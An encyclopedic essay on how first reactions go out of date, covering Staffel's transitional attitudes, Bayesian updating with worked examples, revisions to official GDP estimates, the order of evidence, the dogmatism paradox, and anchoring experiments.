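# First reactions to new information: anchoring, belief updating and premature conclusions

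## What a first reaction is and how it becomes outdated

A first reaction is the judgement a person makes on receiving information, before fully reasoning it through. For example, a driver hears a new noise from the engine and suspects the exhaust, or a reader sees a headline about a medical study and believes the finding. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask what a person ought to think at a given moment, while psychologists of judgement measure what people do think and how far they change their minds afterwards.

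Both fields use a few of the same terms. A hypothesis is a claim that someone is weighing, such as that Fred committed the murder. Evidence is information that bears on whether a hypothesis is true. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true, so a person who is 90% confident has a credence of 0.9. Outright belief does not come in degrees. For example, someone may simply believe that a shop is open and go there.

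A first reaction is outdated when the evidence a person already has, or is about to receive, supports a different judgement. The remedy depends on the cause. If the person answered from memory, the remedy is to look at the case at hand. If they have not finished thinking, it is to think more, and if the evidence is early and will change, it is mostly to wait.

### Old answers, unfinished reasoning and early evidence

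The quickest way to respond to news is to remember an answer instead of working one out. In *Cached Thoughts* (2007), Yudkowsky named this after the computer cache, which stores the results of earlier operations for later lookup. He argued that because most neurons fire only 10 to 20 times a second, and none more than about 200 times, any mental operation has to finish within roughly 100 successive steps, however many run in parallel. A brain this slow would have to rely heavily on stored results. Yudkowsky guessed that most human thinking consists of such lookups. His argument makes the guess plausible, but it doesn't include any measurement of how much thinking works this way.

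The everyday example in the post is a man whose neighbour once told him how to remove a chimney: knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks to drop a level, knock those out, and repeat. Years later, when the man wanted to remove his own chimney, he remembered the advice and followed it, and it went badly. (He had told the story in *Fine Homebuilding* and later commented on the post.) The neighbour had no special knowledge of chimneys, and a little questioning would probably have exposed the flaw in the idea. The man acted on a judgement that was years old and took no account of the actual chimney.

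Yudkowsky suspected that the man would have examined the plan harder if he had thought of it himself, since a conclusion that comes from someone else seems to have been checked already. One commenter objected that the computing term fits badly, because a computer's cache holds results that the machine worked out at least once, while many cached thoughts were never worked out by the person who holds them. LessWrong's glossary entry *Cached Thought* covers both kinds, defining cached thoughts as ideas, attitudes and beliefs that a person formed in the past and has not re-evaluated since.

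Another commenter pointed out that nobody has time to rework everything, and suggested sharing the work. If 100 people each rework 10 different stored answers, and 1 answer in 100 comes out differently, the group has reworked 1,000 answers and needs to tell one another about only 10. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that people should "always think afresh", but it leaves open how to choose which answers are worth reworking.

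A first reaction can also lag behind the evidence when someone has not finished reasoning about it. Suppose a customer compares two phone plans, one at $20 a month and one at $25, and takes the $20 plan to be cheaper. The same page lists a $120 joining fee for the $20 plan, so over a year it costs $360, while the other costs $300. The customer has read the prices and the fee but has not yet added them up.

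Now suppose that the customer does the sum, but *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, will publish a guide to phone plans tomorrow. *Suspension in Inquiry* (Julia Staffel, 2024) gives this as a case where better evidence is on its way, which seems a good reason to wait before deciding. Early evidence can also be wrong, as when the first report of a train crash gives a number of injured and hospitals correct it by evening. However carefully a reader thinks about the early figure, they will have to think again after the correction. Their earlier judgement still counts as a first reaction, because the reasoning needed includes taking the correction into account.

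### Transitional and terminal attitudes

Philosophers had written much about gathering evidence and about justified conclusions, but rather little about the states of mind in between. Staffel named these states "transitional attitudes" in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* (2019). An attitude, in this literature, is a state of mind towards a claim, such as believing it, suspending judgement on it or having a credence of 0.7 in it. A terminal attitude is one that a person reaches after working out what the evidence shows. A transitional attitude is one that the person holds towards a possible answer at the start of that work or during it.

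In an example of this distinction, Manny has committed a murder and planted evidence to frame Fred. Detective Fletcher inspects the evidence and reacts as Manny planned, becoming 90% confident that Fred is guilty. She then re-examines the same evidence more carefully, notices that parts of it are inconsistent, and lowers her confidence to 2%. She has gathered no new evidence, so the 88-point drop comes entirely from thinking. In a variant, the closer look leaves her 50% confident that Fred was framed, and she has to return to the scene to find the deciding evidence. That 50% is her conclusion from one round of thinking, although the investigation continues.

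The other character, Una, is a beginning logic student. Her test asks whether a certain formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true no matter which of its parts are true. She starts out 50% confident that it is. She then writes out a truth table, which covers every combination of true and false parts, and her confidence rises to 80%, but no higher because she might have made a mistake. With enough time, she would check the result with a step-by-step proof and become virtually certain. In the interrupted version, time runs out during the proof, and she answers "tautology" based on her 80% confidence.

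Staffel finds several differences between the two kinds of attitude. Terminal attitudes are fairly stable. People usually change them only when they get new information or a reason to distrust their own reasoning. A transitional credence reflects the reasoning so far and changes as soon as the reasoning moves on. People also use their conclusions to revise related beliefs, whereas a transitional credence mostly stays inside the deliberation that produced it. Fletcher, at 90% confidence, would not yet rethink everything she knows about Fred's friends. And people are reluctant to assert or act on a transitional credence unless they have to, as Una does under time pressure. Someone in the middle of a hard problem who has to give an answer will tend to reply "I can't tell yet", or will name the likely answer and add that they need to think more.

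These claims about how rational people typically behave rest on examples. Experiments are needed to establish whether people actually keep their provisional credences separate from their other beliefs, and Staffel calls for closer study of this.

Whether a credence is transitional or terminal depends on what the person is doing, so the credence alone doesn't show which kind it is. A less careful student might stop at 80% after the truth table and hand in the paper, and for that student 80% would be terminal. An opinion formed partway through an inquiry can also be terminal. Fletcher finds Camel cigarette butts at the scene, and Fred smokes Camels, but the butts have filters and she has only ever seen him smoke unfiltered ones. Her resulting confidence that Fred did not drop them settles that question, although she has not yet solved the murder.

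A conclusion can also become provisional again. In Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* (2023), Claire and Mallory split a lunch bill. Claire calculates that they owe $25 each, and Mallory calculates $27. Claire is right, but neither of them knows that, and each now has reason to suspect she has made a mistake. It makes sense for both to treat their answers as provisional and redo the sum, even though the bill hasn't changed.

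### "I believe it, but let me think"

Staffel holds that people can have credences or suspend judgement partway through reasoning, but not outright beliefs about the answer. This restriction relies on Jane Friedman's view that believing an answer means treating the question as closed, so it is incoherent to believe an answer while still inquiring into the question. On this view, Fletcher does not yet believe that Fred did it when she is 90% confident that he did. She forms a belief only at the end, when she concludes that he did not. Readers who reject Friedman's view can substitute their own account of belief and still keep the distinction between transitional and terminal attitudes.

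Ordinary speech is a problem for the restriction. People say "I believe it, but let me think", and they seem neither confused nor insincere. In *Unsettled Belief*, Beddor bases an objection on a similar remark. Abby gets into a cab for JFK airport, and the driver asks which terminal. She says she believes her flight leaves from terminal 7, but she isn't sure and will check. If believing closed the question, checking would waste her time and phone data. The same pattern appears in a State Department press briefing and on a message board for truck owners.

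Defenders of the view that belief settles questions have several ways out, and Beddor tries to block each of them.

- Perhaps "I believe" only softens a statement and reports no belief. But a third party can say that Abby believes it's terminal 7 and isn't sure, and there the phrase softens nothing.
- Perhaps "believe" strictly means certainty and Abby is speaking loosely, as people say "it's 3:00" at 3:01. But nobody can say "it's 3:00, but really it's 3:01", while "I believe it, but I'm not sure" sounds fine.
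- Perhaps Abby loses her belief halfway through the sentence, when the doubt strikes her. But she could just as well voice the doubt first and the belief second.
- Perhaps she keeps a disposition to treat the matter as settled, and the ease of checking overrides it. But she could check just as easily that the airport hasn't closed in the last 20 minutes, and doesn't bother.

Abby's case bears more directly on Friedman's view than on Staffel's. Abby has finished consulting her memory and wants further evidence, so her belief could be the terminal attitude of a very short deliberation. Staffel's restriction applies to the person who says "let me think", because that person means to go back over evidence they already have. Still, it is hard to see why the remark should be acceptable before checking a phone but not before thinking for a minute.

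A more promising defence is that the word "belief" covers more than one state. Marcus, in *'Belief' and Belief*, accepts that people use it for a weak state that demands little evidence, but denies that they use it only for that. Silva, in *On Believing and Being Convinced*, treats thinking, believing, being sure and being certain as thresholds on a single scale of conviction. On either view, someone who believes a claim but still wants to think about it has something weaker than a settled opinion. The restriction then holds for settled belief, more or less by definition, but fails for the weaker state that people often report in the same words. Staffel's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2025 article titled "Are there transitional beliefs? – I think so?", which reads as a hesitant retreat from the 2019 position.

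### Priors, intuitions and prejudices

A first reaction is similar to several familiar concepts, including a prior, which is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Fletcher had some prior about Fred before she saw the scene, presumably a low one. Her 90% was a response to the evidence, so it was not her prior. It also was not the credence that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising credences, would have produced from everything she had seen, because she had not yet noticed what mattered most.

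An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without reasoning that the person could spell out. A first reaction is defined by when it arises, so it can rest on explicit reasoning. Una's 80%, for example, is not an intuition, because she can support it with a truth table. A chess master's sense that a move is bad may well be an intuition, and it may also be the master's final judgement of the move.

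A prejudice exists before the information arrives and changes little afterwards. Fletcher's judgement, by contrast, changed with what she noticed, first towards Fred's guilt and then away from it. Cached thoughts are closer to prejudice because they also exist before the information arrives. But the man with the chimney had no stake in his neighbour's method and would probably have dropped it if he had asked himself where it came from.

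Staffel also distinguishes transitional attitudes from two states that philosophers of science discuss. Accepting a claim means choosing to treat it as true for some purpose, as people do when they calculate with Newtonian physics while believing it is incorrect. Fletcher, by contrast, does not choose to be 90% confident. Adopting a working hypothesis, in Michele Palmira's account, means leaning towards one answer and directing the inquiry at it. That leaning is fairly steady and favours a single answer, whereas transitional credences apply to every answer still being considered and change as the person thinks.

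### Outdated without being irrational

Fletcher's 90% was far off. It was also unjustified by the usual standards, which require that a person's total evidence support the attitude and that the person hold it because of that evidence, but Fletcher's evidence pointed to Fred's innocence from the start. Una fails too, by the usual probabilistic standard, which requires full confidence in every logical truth, even from students who have yet to do the work.

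Staffel thinks these verdicts are mistaken. It would have been irrational for Fletcher to think Fred innocent before she noticed the inconsistencies. Transitional attitudes therefore need their own standard, which *Suspension in Inquiry* calls *pro tem* rationality (rationality for the time being). It requires the person to be using a permissible method of settling the question, which rules out solving a murder by astrology. The attitude must also fit both the evidence the person has considered so far and how they have considered it.

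The standard does not excuse haste. Detective Tupper, who is prone to jumping to conclusions, forms a belief from part of his evidence, although he has another fact that undercuts it. Because he has reached a conclusion, the ordinary standard applies to him, and he fails it. The standard does little to excuse a retrieved answer either, since the man with the chimney had considered hardly any evidence for his judgement to fit.

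A rival view avoids the need for a second standard by treating reasoning as a source of new evidence. On this view, Fletcher's evidence did point to Fred at the start, and her later thinking added evidence against his guilt. Staffel replies that this leads to a regress. Suppose that a justified belief must rest on the total evidence and requires the insight that this evidence supports it. If that insight is new evidence, the total grows, and the person needs another insight about the larger total, and so on. A more modest version avoids the regress by counting only the intermediate steps of difficult inferences as new evidence. Staffel answers that Fletcher may not need any intermediate step and may only have to hold the right facts in mind together. The argument matters for theories of evidence, but it makes little difference to Fletcher's case, since the rival view also makes her initial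 90% reasonable.

*Unfinished Business* (Staffel 2025) develops the position at book length, with a chapter on each condition of pro tem rationality and one on objections and replies. It pairs pro tem rationality with *pro toto* rationality, the standard for conclusions, and applies both to doubts about one's own reasoning, to learning logical truths and to philosophy. The most developed objection to any part of this view is still the one about belief, and it does not undermine the account of provisional credences.

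Waiting can be reasonable in the same way. In another of Staffel's cases, Fletcher expects a DNA result tomorrow that will probably show who committed a murder. The evidence she already has points to the gardener, and she would see that with a couple more hours of thought, but she stops for the night undecided. Her indecision doesn't yet reflect the evidence she has or the evidence still to come. It is still rational given how far she has thought the case through, and it would be even if she expected no DNA result.

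A judgement can therefore be outdated even if it was reasonable when the person made it. Fletcher's 90% was a fair response to what she had noticed by then. But she would have been at fault if she had charged Fred based on it when she still had the afternoon free to go over the evidence.

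## How new information should change a belief

Detective Fletcher changed her mind by going back over evidence she already had. When the evidence is new, Bayes' rule gives how far a credence should move. The rule is named after the 18th-century clergyman Thomas Bayes and is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then one multiplication:

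posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the credence that replaces the prior after updating on the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose Ruth finds a damp patch on her kitchen wall and wonders whether a pipe behind it is leaking. In houses like hers, about one damp patch in five comes from a pipe, so she starts with a probability of 20%. Over the next two weeks she receives three signals, meaning pieces of evidence whose reliability she can estimate.

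- The water meter moves overnight with every tap off. This has a probability of 0.6 if a pipe is leaking, since a slow leak may not register, and 0.2 if not, since a toilet may be running. The likelihood ratio is 3.
- A week later the patch is no bigger. The probabilities are 0.4 with a leak and 0.8 without one, which gives a ratio of 1/2.
- A plumber's thermal camera shows a cold streak along the line of the pipe. The probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a ratio of 6.

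| After | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a leak | Credence |
|--|--|--|--|
| The damp patch alone | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The meter | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The unchanged patch | 1/2 | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| The camera | 6 | 9 to 4 | 69% |

If the plumber had come first, Ruth's belief would have risen to 60%, fallen to 43% when the patch didn't grow, and risen to 69% after she checked the meter. The final figure is the same because the three ratios multiply to 9 in any order.

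The calculation assumes that the signals are independent, given whether the pipe leaks. If a neighbour had read the same meter and told Ruth that it moved, his report would have added almost no evidence. If she had counted it as a second signal with a ratio of 3, she would have reached 69% from a single meter. People make the same mistake when they read one news agency story in three newspapers and count it as three reports.

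Bayes' rule also assumes that the person has already worked out what each piece of evidence implies, so it applies to Ruth's changes of mind but not to Fletcher's.

### Revisions that nobody can predict

Before Ruth looks at the meter, she can work out where her credence might go. If the meter has moved, she will go to 43%. If it hasn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 1/2, and she will go to 11%. She can also work out how probable each result is. The chance that the meter has moved is 0.2 × 0.6 plus 0.8 × 0.2, which comes to 28%, and that leaves 72% for the other result. Weighting each posterior by its probability gives

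0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% = 12% + 8% = 20%

which is the credence she started with.

This holds for any evidence. The first product is the probability that the pipe leaks and the meter has moved, and the second is the probability that the pipe leaks and the meter hasn't moved. Together they cover every case in which the pipe leaks, so they add up to the prior.

Ruth should therefore expect her credence to change by about 13 points on average, but the expected rises and falls cancel out. A drop is more likely than a rise but would be smaller. There is a 72% chance that her credence will fall by 9 points and a 28% chance that it will rise by 23. She can't reasonably expect the meter to make her less confident on average. If she did, she would already have a reason to be less confident, and she should lower her credence before checking the meter.

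The same reasoning gives a test for first reactions. Suppose a reader gets excited about every headline announcing a medical breakthrough but has usually cooled off by the end of the week. The reader could have predicted the cooling, so the first reactions were too strong, even though each change of mind may look like a sensible response to new details. The remedy is to start out less excited. A reader with well-judged first reactions would also revise them often, sometimes by a lot, but the increases and decreases in confidence would roughly balance out.

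A single change of mind isn't enough to tell which kind of reader someone is, so the test has to compare many first judgements with the later ones. Psychologists have run experiments on how far people depart from Bayes' rule, and government statisticians have published first estimates and revisions for decades.

### News or noise in official first estimates

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces, about 30 days after each quarter ends. Much of the source data has not arrived by then, so the bureau fills the gaps with projections. It publishes a second estimate a month later and a third a month after that. It updates the figures again every autumn and overhauls the accounts about every five years.

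Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, asked what kind of first judgement these estimates are. They studied gross national product (GNP), then the headline measure, and described two extremes. To see how these differ, imagine two statistical offices in a country where growth is usually about 2%. Both run the same early survey, whose errors are as large as the real variation in growth, and both get a result of 6%.

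The first office publishes 6%. Half of the excess over 2% is probably survey error, so the better data will tend to bring the figure down to about 4%. Mankiw and Shapiro call such error noise, and anyone who knows that the office's first estimates contain it can predict that the highest figures will fall and the lowest will rise. The second office adjusts for the expected error before publishing and reports 4%. Its later revisions reflect only news, meaning information that nobody had at the time, and are as likely to go up as down.

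A revision that only removes noise is correlated with the first estimate and uncorrelated with the final one, while the reverse is true of a revision that only adds news. A forecast that makes good use of limited information also varies less than the thing it forecasts, so estimates should become more spread out over successive revisions if the revisions contain news, and less spread out if they remove noise.

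Mankiw and Shapiro tracked five successive estimates of growth for each of 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. The earliest came 15 days before the quarter ended, and the last was the figure as of February 1985. For growth before adjusting for inflation, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose from 4.0 percentage points in the earliest estimates to 5.7 in the last. Revisions were not significantly correlated with earlier estimates, but most were clearly correlated with later ones. Interest rates, stock prices and the season did not help predict the revisions either. The results for inflation-adjusted growth were similar but less decisive.

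The one clear exception was that the bureau tended to raise its figures between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter, when average inflation-adjusted growth went from 2.2% to 2.5%. A user who knew this could have added the 0.3 percentage points a month early. Mankiw and Shapiro thought the pattern might be a statistical accident, since these revisions were small. They also warned that other predictable patterns might go undetected in such a short series.

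The Federal Reserve's early figures for the US money supply turned out to be closer to noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the bureau's staff meet to judge and adjust their estimates before release, while the Federal Reserve may hesitate to use discretion in estimating a quantity that it also controls. If so, the bureau's first figures passed the test partly because staff had corrected the raw data using what they knew about the economy.

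An estimate can pass this test and still be far off. In those years, if the first detailed estimate showed no growth, a user could be only 80% confident that the final figure would lie between −2.8% and +2.8%. *The Nature of GNP Revisions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that revisions over 1974–84 averaged 1.6 percentage points, regardless of direction, while growth averaged 2.9%.

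More recent figures are somewhat better. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, calculated the bureau's revisions to inflation-adjusted GDP growth for 1999–2022, in percentage points:

| Revision to the first estimate | Average size, ignoring direction | Average, counting direction |
|--|--|--|
| By the second estimate | 0.45 | +0.10 |
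| By the third estimate | 0.58 | +0.17 |
| By the latest estimate | 1.21 | 0.00 |

Over the long run, the bureau changed its first estimates by more than a point on average, and the increases and cuts cancelled out exactly. The early estimates are better at showing whether the economy grew or shrank, and were right about this 95% of the time (BEA, 2023). The early revisions are also getting smaller. BEA (2026) put the average change between the first and third estimates at 0.52 points for 2000–2024 and reported that it had more than halved since 2010–14, partly because the Census Bureau began supplying trade and inventory data in time for the first estimate.

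Fixler and colleagues conclude that most of the revisions come from new information and few from systematic error. An average revision of zero only partly supports this, because it rules out a constant bias in one direction but not random survey errors, which would also average out to zero. To separate news from noise, someone would have to repeat Mankiw and Shapiro's correlations on the newer data.

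Some parts of GDP also look more predictable than the total. The bureau later revised its first estimates of growth in business spending on structures, such as factories and offices, up by 3.0 points on average. These revisions have a standard deviation of 10.3 points over 96 quarters, so if the quarters are independent, the standard error is about 1.05. The average is then nearly three standard errors above zero, more than chance would usually produce, although Fixler and colleagues report that no component's average differs significantly from zero. Errors in the components can offset one another in the total, as Mankiw and Shapiro noted when they explained why another economist could predict revisions to inventories.

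A recent revision led to a political dispute. On October 29, 2026, five days before the midterm elections, the bureau estimated third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.4% (BEA, *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). On November 25 it raised the figure to 4.3%, citing stronger business investment and consumer spending (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). President Trump called the first figure "FAKE" and the difference a "massive, and purposeful, error". *Trump demands investigation into GDP data revisions* (Brown, 2026) noted that he gave no evidence for this and that the bureau had made a larger first revision, of 1.2 points, in 2020. The bureau sets its release dates in advance and without regard to elections, according to *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake' and demands an investigation* (Boak, 2026).

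Bayes' rule helps to judge how much the 0.9-point revision counts in favour of the accusation. If first revisions follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Fixler and colleagues found, the bureau will raise a figure by 0.9 points or more in about 9% of quarters without any misconduct. Even if deliberate understatement made such an increase certain, the likelihood ratio would be only about 11. Someone who thought beforehand that there was 1 chance in 1,000 of misconduct should move to about 1 in 90. (Revisions have shrunk in recent years, so the ratio could be a few times higher, but the accusation would still be improbable.)

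The accusation would be stronger if there were a pattern, such as revisions that regularly went one way after elections. Recent revisions have gone in different directions. BEA (2026) cut its estimate of GDP growth for the last quarter of 2025 by 0.7 points, to 0.7%. It kept its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), then raised it to 2.2% by the end of October.

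### The order of evidence

Ruth reached 69% whichever signal came first. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly calls the general principle the commutativity of evidence. So far as reasonable belief depends on a person's total evidence, the order in which they acquired it makes no difference. Many philosophers treat this as a requirement for any theory of rational belief.

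The principle allows for cases where the order is itself informative. A witness who picks out a suspect and then sees the suspect's photograph in the newspaper is more convincing than one who sees the photograph first. The order is a further fact about how the witness came to recognise the suspect, so the total evidence differs between the two cases.

Some natural ways of taking other people's opinions into account break the principle that the order of evidence shouldn't matter. Suppose someone is 40% confident of a claim and meets two equally well-informed people, one at 80% and the other at 20%. If they split the difference with each in turn, they go to 60% and then back to 40%. In the opposite order, they go to 30% and then up to 55%. *The commutativity of evidence* (2013) raises this as a problem for the view that people should move towards the opinions of their peers. The article also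 suggests some ways to defend the view. An obvious repair is to wait until everyone has spoken and average all the opinions at once.

In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg use a similar case, in which a reader with a credence of 40% finds that a newspaper columnist's is 80%. They show that order independence strongly favours merging the two credences by multiplying their odds, as Bayes' rule does, rather than by averaging them. For example, credences of 40%, 80% and 20% are odds of 2 to 3, 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, and their product is 2 to 3, or 40%, in any order.

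### Evidence that is itself uncertain

In the worked example, Ruth was sure that the meter had moved. Suppose instead that she checks it by torchlight and comes away only 70% confident that it did. Bayes' rule in its usual form doesn't apply, because it treats the evidence as certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed an extension in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which philosophers call Jeffrey conditionalization. It takes the credence that Ruth would have in each case and weights it by how confident she now is of that case:

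0.7 × 43% + 0.3 × 11% = 33%

Critics objected that this rule makes the order of evidence matter. If Ruth looks at the dial again and is now only 40% confident that it has moved, her credence in a leak becomes 0.4 × 43% + 0.6 × 11%, or 24%. If the 40% had come first and the 70% second, she would have finished at 33%, because the later figure replaces the earlier one.

*Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell 2019) summarises Marc Lange's defence, which is that swapping the figures doesn't swap the experiences. Before looking at all, Ruth starts out 28% confident that the dial has moved. Her first look raises this to 70%, multiplying the odds by 6, and her second lowers it to 40%, multiplying them by 2/7. If she has the same two looks in reverse order, her confidence goes from 28% to 10% and then to 40%, and her credence in a leak still ends at 24%. The figure of 70% depended partly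 on what she thought beforehand, so the same look produces a different figure when it comes second.

Describing each look by its effect on the odds restores order independence, but it is easy to get wrong. Jeffrey himself tried to state a condition for order independence using relevance quotients, which divide the new probability of each possibility by the old one. The mathematician Carl Wagner found a subtle error in the condition, and Jeffrey corrected it. The method can also mislead in practice. If Ruth took ten looks in the same bad light and multiplied the odds by 6 each time, she would become almost certain, although she would learn little from the tenth look that she had not learned from the first.

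Cassell accepts that Lange has looked for order independence in the right place, but uses this point to argue against Jeffrey's rule. If the figures that people put into the rule already contain their earlier opinions, those figures shouldn't count as evidence. The rule is then defective either because its inputs don't commute or because it takes the wrong inputs. The second criticism seems fair as a complaint that the rule is incomplete. Ruth can apply the rule once she is 70% confident, but she can't use it to judge whether the torchlight should have made her 70% confident.

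Weisberg's *Commutativity or Holism?* raises a deeper difficulty, which also affects ordinary conditionalization. Most philosophers also accept holism, the view that what we should conclude from an experience always depends on background assumptions. If Ruth already knows that her torch flickers and makes dials seem to move, she should give what she sees little weight. If she learns about the torch only afterwards, she should take back most of the confidence she gained.

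Jeffrey's rule doesn't let her do this. At the start, the state of the torch has no bearing on whether the meter has moved. When she looks, the rule changes her confidence that the meter has moved but leaves alone every probability that is conditional on its having moved or not, so the two questions remain unconnected. Learning about the torch afterwards then has no effect on that confidence, and the order in which she learns the two things matters. Weisberg concludes that neither form of conditionalization can satisfy both holism and order independence.

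Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg's argument applies the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. Looking by torchlight changes some of the conditional probabilities that must stay fixed for the rule to apply. Ruth should divide the possibilities more finely, by both whether the meter moved and whether the torch flickers. She can then withdraw her confidence when she hears about the torch. Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument and offers a new updating rule for evidence whose meaning depends on a theory. The new rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization when the meaning doesn't depend on a theory.

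Wagner's reply seems adequate for Ruth, who can list the ways a torch might fail. It is less help to someone who never thought of the fault they later discover, because people can't divide up possibilities they haven't considered. Both sides agree that the torch and the look should together support the same conclusion in either order, but they disagree about which formal rule gives that result.

### The dogmatism paradox

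A more direct challenge to order independence is the argument that people are entitled to ignore evidence against what they already know. Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture in Cambridge, and Gilbert Harman published the first discussion of it in *Thought* (1973). The argument goes as follows for Kelly's example, the claim that capital punishment deters murder.

1. I know that capital punishment deters murder.
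2. If it does deter murder, then any evidence that it doesn't is misleading, since such evidence points to a false conclusion.
3. If I know something and recognise that something else follows from it, I know that as well.
4. So I know that any evidence against deterrence is misleading.
5. Someone who wants to believe the truth may ignore evidence that they know to be misleading.
6. So I may ignore any evidence against deterrence.

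Each premise seems plausible, yet hardly anyone would consider the conclusion a reasonable policy. The second premise is true by definition. Evidence can be honestly and carefully collected and still be misleading in this sense, as when a fair sample is unrepresentative. The third, which philosophers call a closure principle, describes ordinary deduction. Kelly restates the argument in terms of justified belief, which makes it more worrying, because a justified belief can be false, and people would then be ignoring the evidence that could correct them.

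People sometimes reason this way. Kelly quotes the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend explained that Peirce was no expert, so false arguments might mislead him, and that he already admitted free trade was the true doctrine.

Harman replies that the argument overlooks how new evidence can change what I am justified in believing. On Monday I may be justified in believing the claim, and so in believing that any evidence against it would be misleading. On Tuesday I read a strong study against it. My evidence has changed and may no longer justify the claim. If it doesn't, I have also lost my justification for dismissing the study as misleading.

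The odds form shows this in numbers. Suppose I am 95% confident of the claim, or odds of 19 to 1, and the study's results are 20 times more probable if the claim is false. My odds become 19 to 20, or 49%. The study is misleading only if the claim is true, so my confidence that it is misleading is also 49%, and I can't use Monday's 95% to dismiss it. If the study had been weak, I might still be confident of the claim on Tuesday, but only after giving the study its due weight.

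Under Bayes' rule, a person with a credence of exactly 1 is a dogmatist, because their odds are infinite and no ordinary likelihood ratio will reduce them. If knowledge required that degree of certainty, the paradox would be harder to resolve. But people would give up most of what they say they know, such as where they parked the car, after a surprise or two.

Harman's answer applies only to evidence a person has already seen. Peirce's friend wanted him not to open the newspaper at all, and a person who never reads the opposing case never loses the justification for dismissing it. The objection to that policy is instead that a reader who weighs evidence properly can't expect the newspaper, on average, to move their credence away from the truth, so they have no reason to avoid it except the time it takes. The friend's advice makes sense only if Peirce would give bad arguments too much weight.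 That is possible, but he could then discount what he read instead of refusing to read it.

Kelly uses the dogmatist's policy to show why order independence matters. Suppose someone with no opinion on a question consults two equally reliable authorities, and one says yes and the other no. By Bayes' rule, if the first authority's yes multiplies the odds by 9, the second's no divides them by 9, so the two answers cancel.

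A dogmatist who hears yes from one person and then no from another forms a justified belief from the first answer and dismisses the second as misleading. If they had heard the no first, they would have ended up with the opposite belief, and they could even admit this. Yet they may have chosen whom to see first by tossing a coin, or because one office was closer to home. Kelly treats this as decisive against ignoring contrary evidence, but he defends the milder habit of examining such evidence more closely than evidence that agrees with one's view.

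## Anchoring on a number

People who have just considered a number tend to give estimates close to it, even when the number has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call this anchoring and the number an anchor. In the standard experiment, participants first compare a quantity with the anchor and then estimate the quantity. For example, they say whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres, then estimate its height. Participants asked about 800 metres give higher estimates on average than those asked about 100 metres.

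The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

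The anchoring index measures the size of the effect. It divides the gap between the median estimates by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 = 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. By Bayes' rule, the index for a wheel of fortune should be 0. The wheel is just as likely to stop at 65 whether African countries hold many seats or few, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change anyone's credence.

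An anchor is different from a first impression, such as Detective Fletcher's early confidence that Fred was guilty. A first impression is already a judgement and usually rests on some evidence, whereas the people who watched the wheel stop at 65 had not judged anything yet. Doctors also use "anchoring" for sticking to a first diagnosis, but a diagnosis is a conclusion about a patient and rarely a number, so experiments with wheels can't show how often doctors make that mistake. An anchor is most like a first judgement when people supply the number themselves. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, knowing that this is too high, and work downwards.

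### How large the effect is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten in *Management Science*, combined 2,601 results, 1,280 of which compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers, with a small correction for small samples. If the answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means about 80% of the high-anchor group answer above the average of the low-anchor group.

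Journals tend to publish striking results and leave out weak ones, which makes averages like this too high. Schley and Weingarten found that this publication bias was extensive, but the anchoring effect was still large after they corrected for it. The results also varied a great deal. About 94% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one situation. Anchoring was weak or absent when people saw a number in passing, when the number measured something else (a weight before a question about length, say), or when it came from a random source. It was also weaker when participants had an incentive to be accurate or had received help resisting the anchor.

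*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. Here too, early studies found strong and consistent anchoring, but later ones found weaker and less consistent effects.

A meta-analysis can't easily establish why some experiments find more anchoring than others, because researchers who pay for accuracy, for example, may also ask different questions or use different anchors. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* therefore reports a single experiment, with 1,968 participants, in which the researchers deliberately varied many of these features. They preregistered the experiment, meaning that they committed to a plan before collecting the data.

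| Feature | Meta-analysis of past studies | Preregistered metastudy |
|--|--|--|
| Random or less informative anchors | Weaker or no anchoring | Weaker anchoring |
| Debiasing | Weaker anchoring | Weaker anchoring |
| Incentives | Weaker anchoring | Little or no difference |
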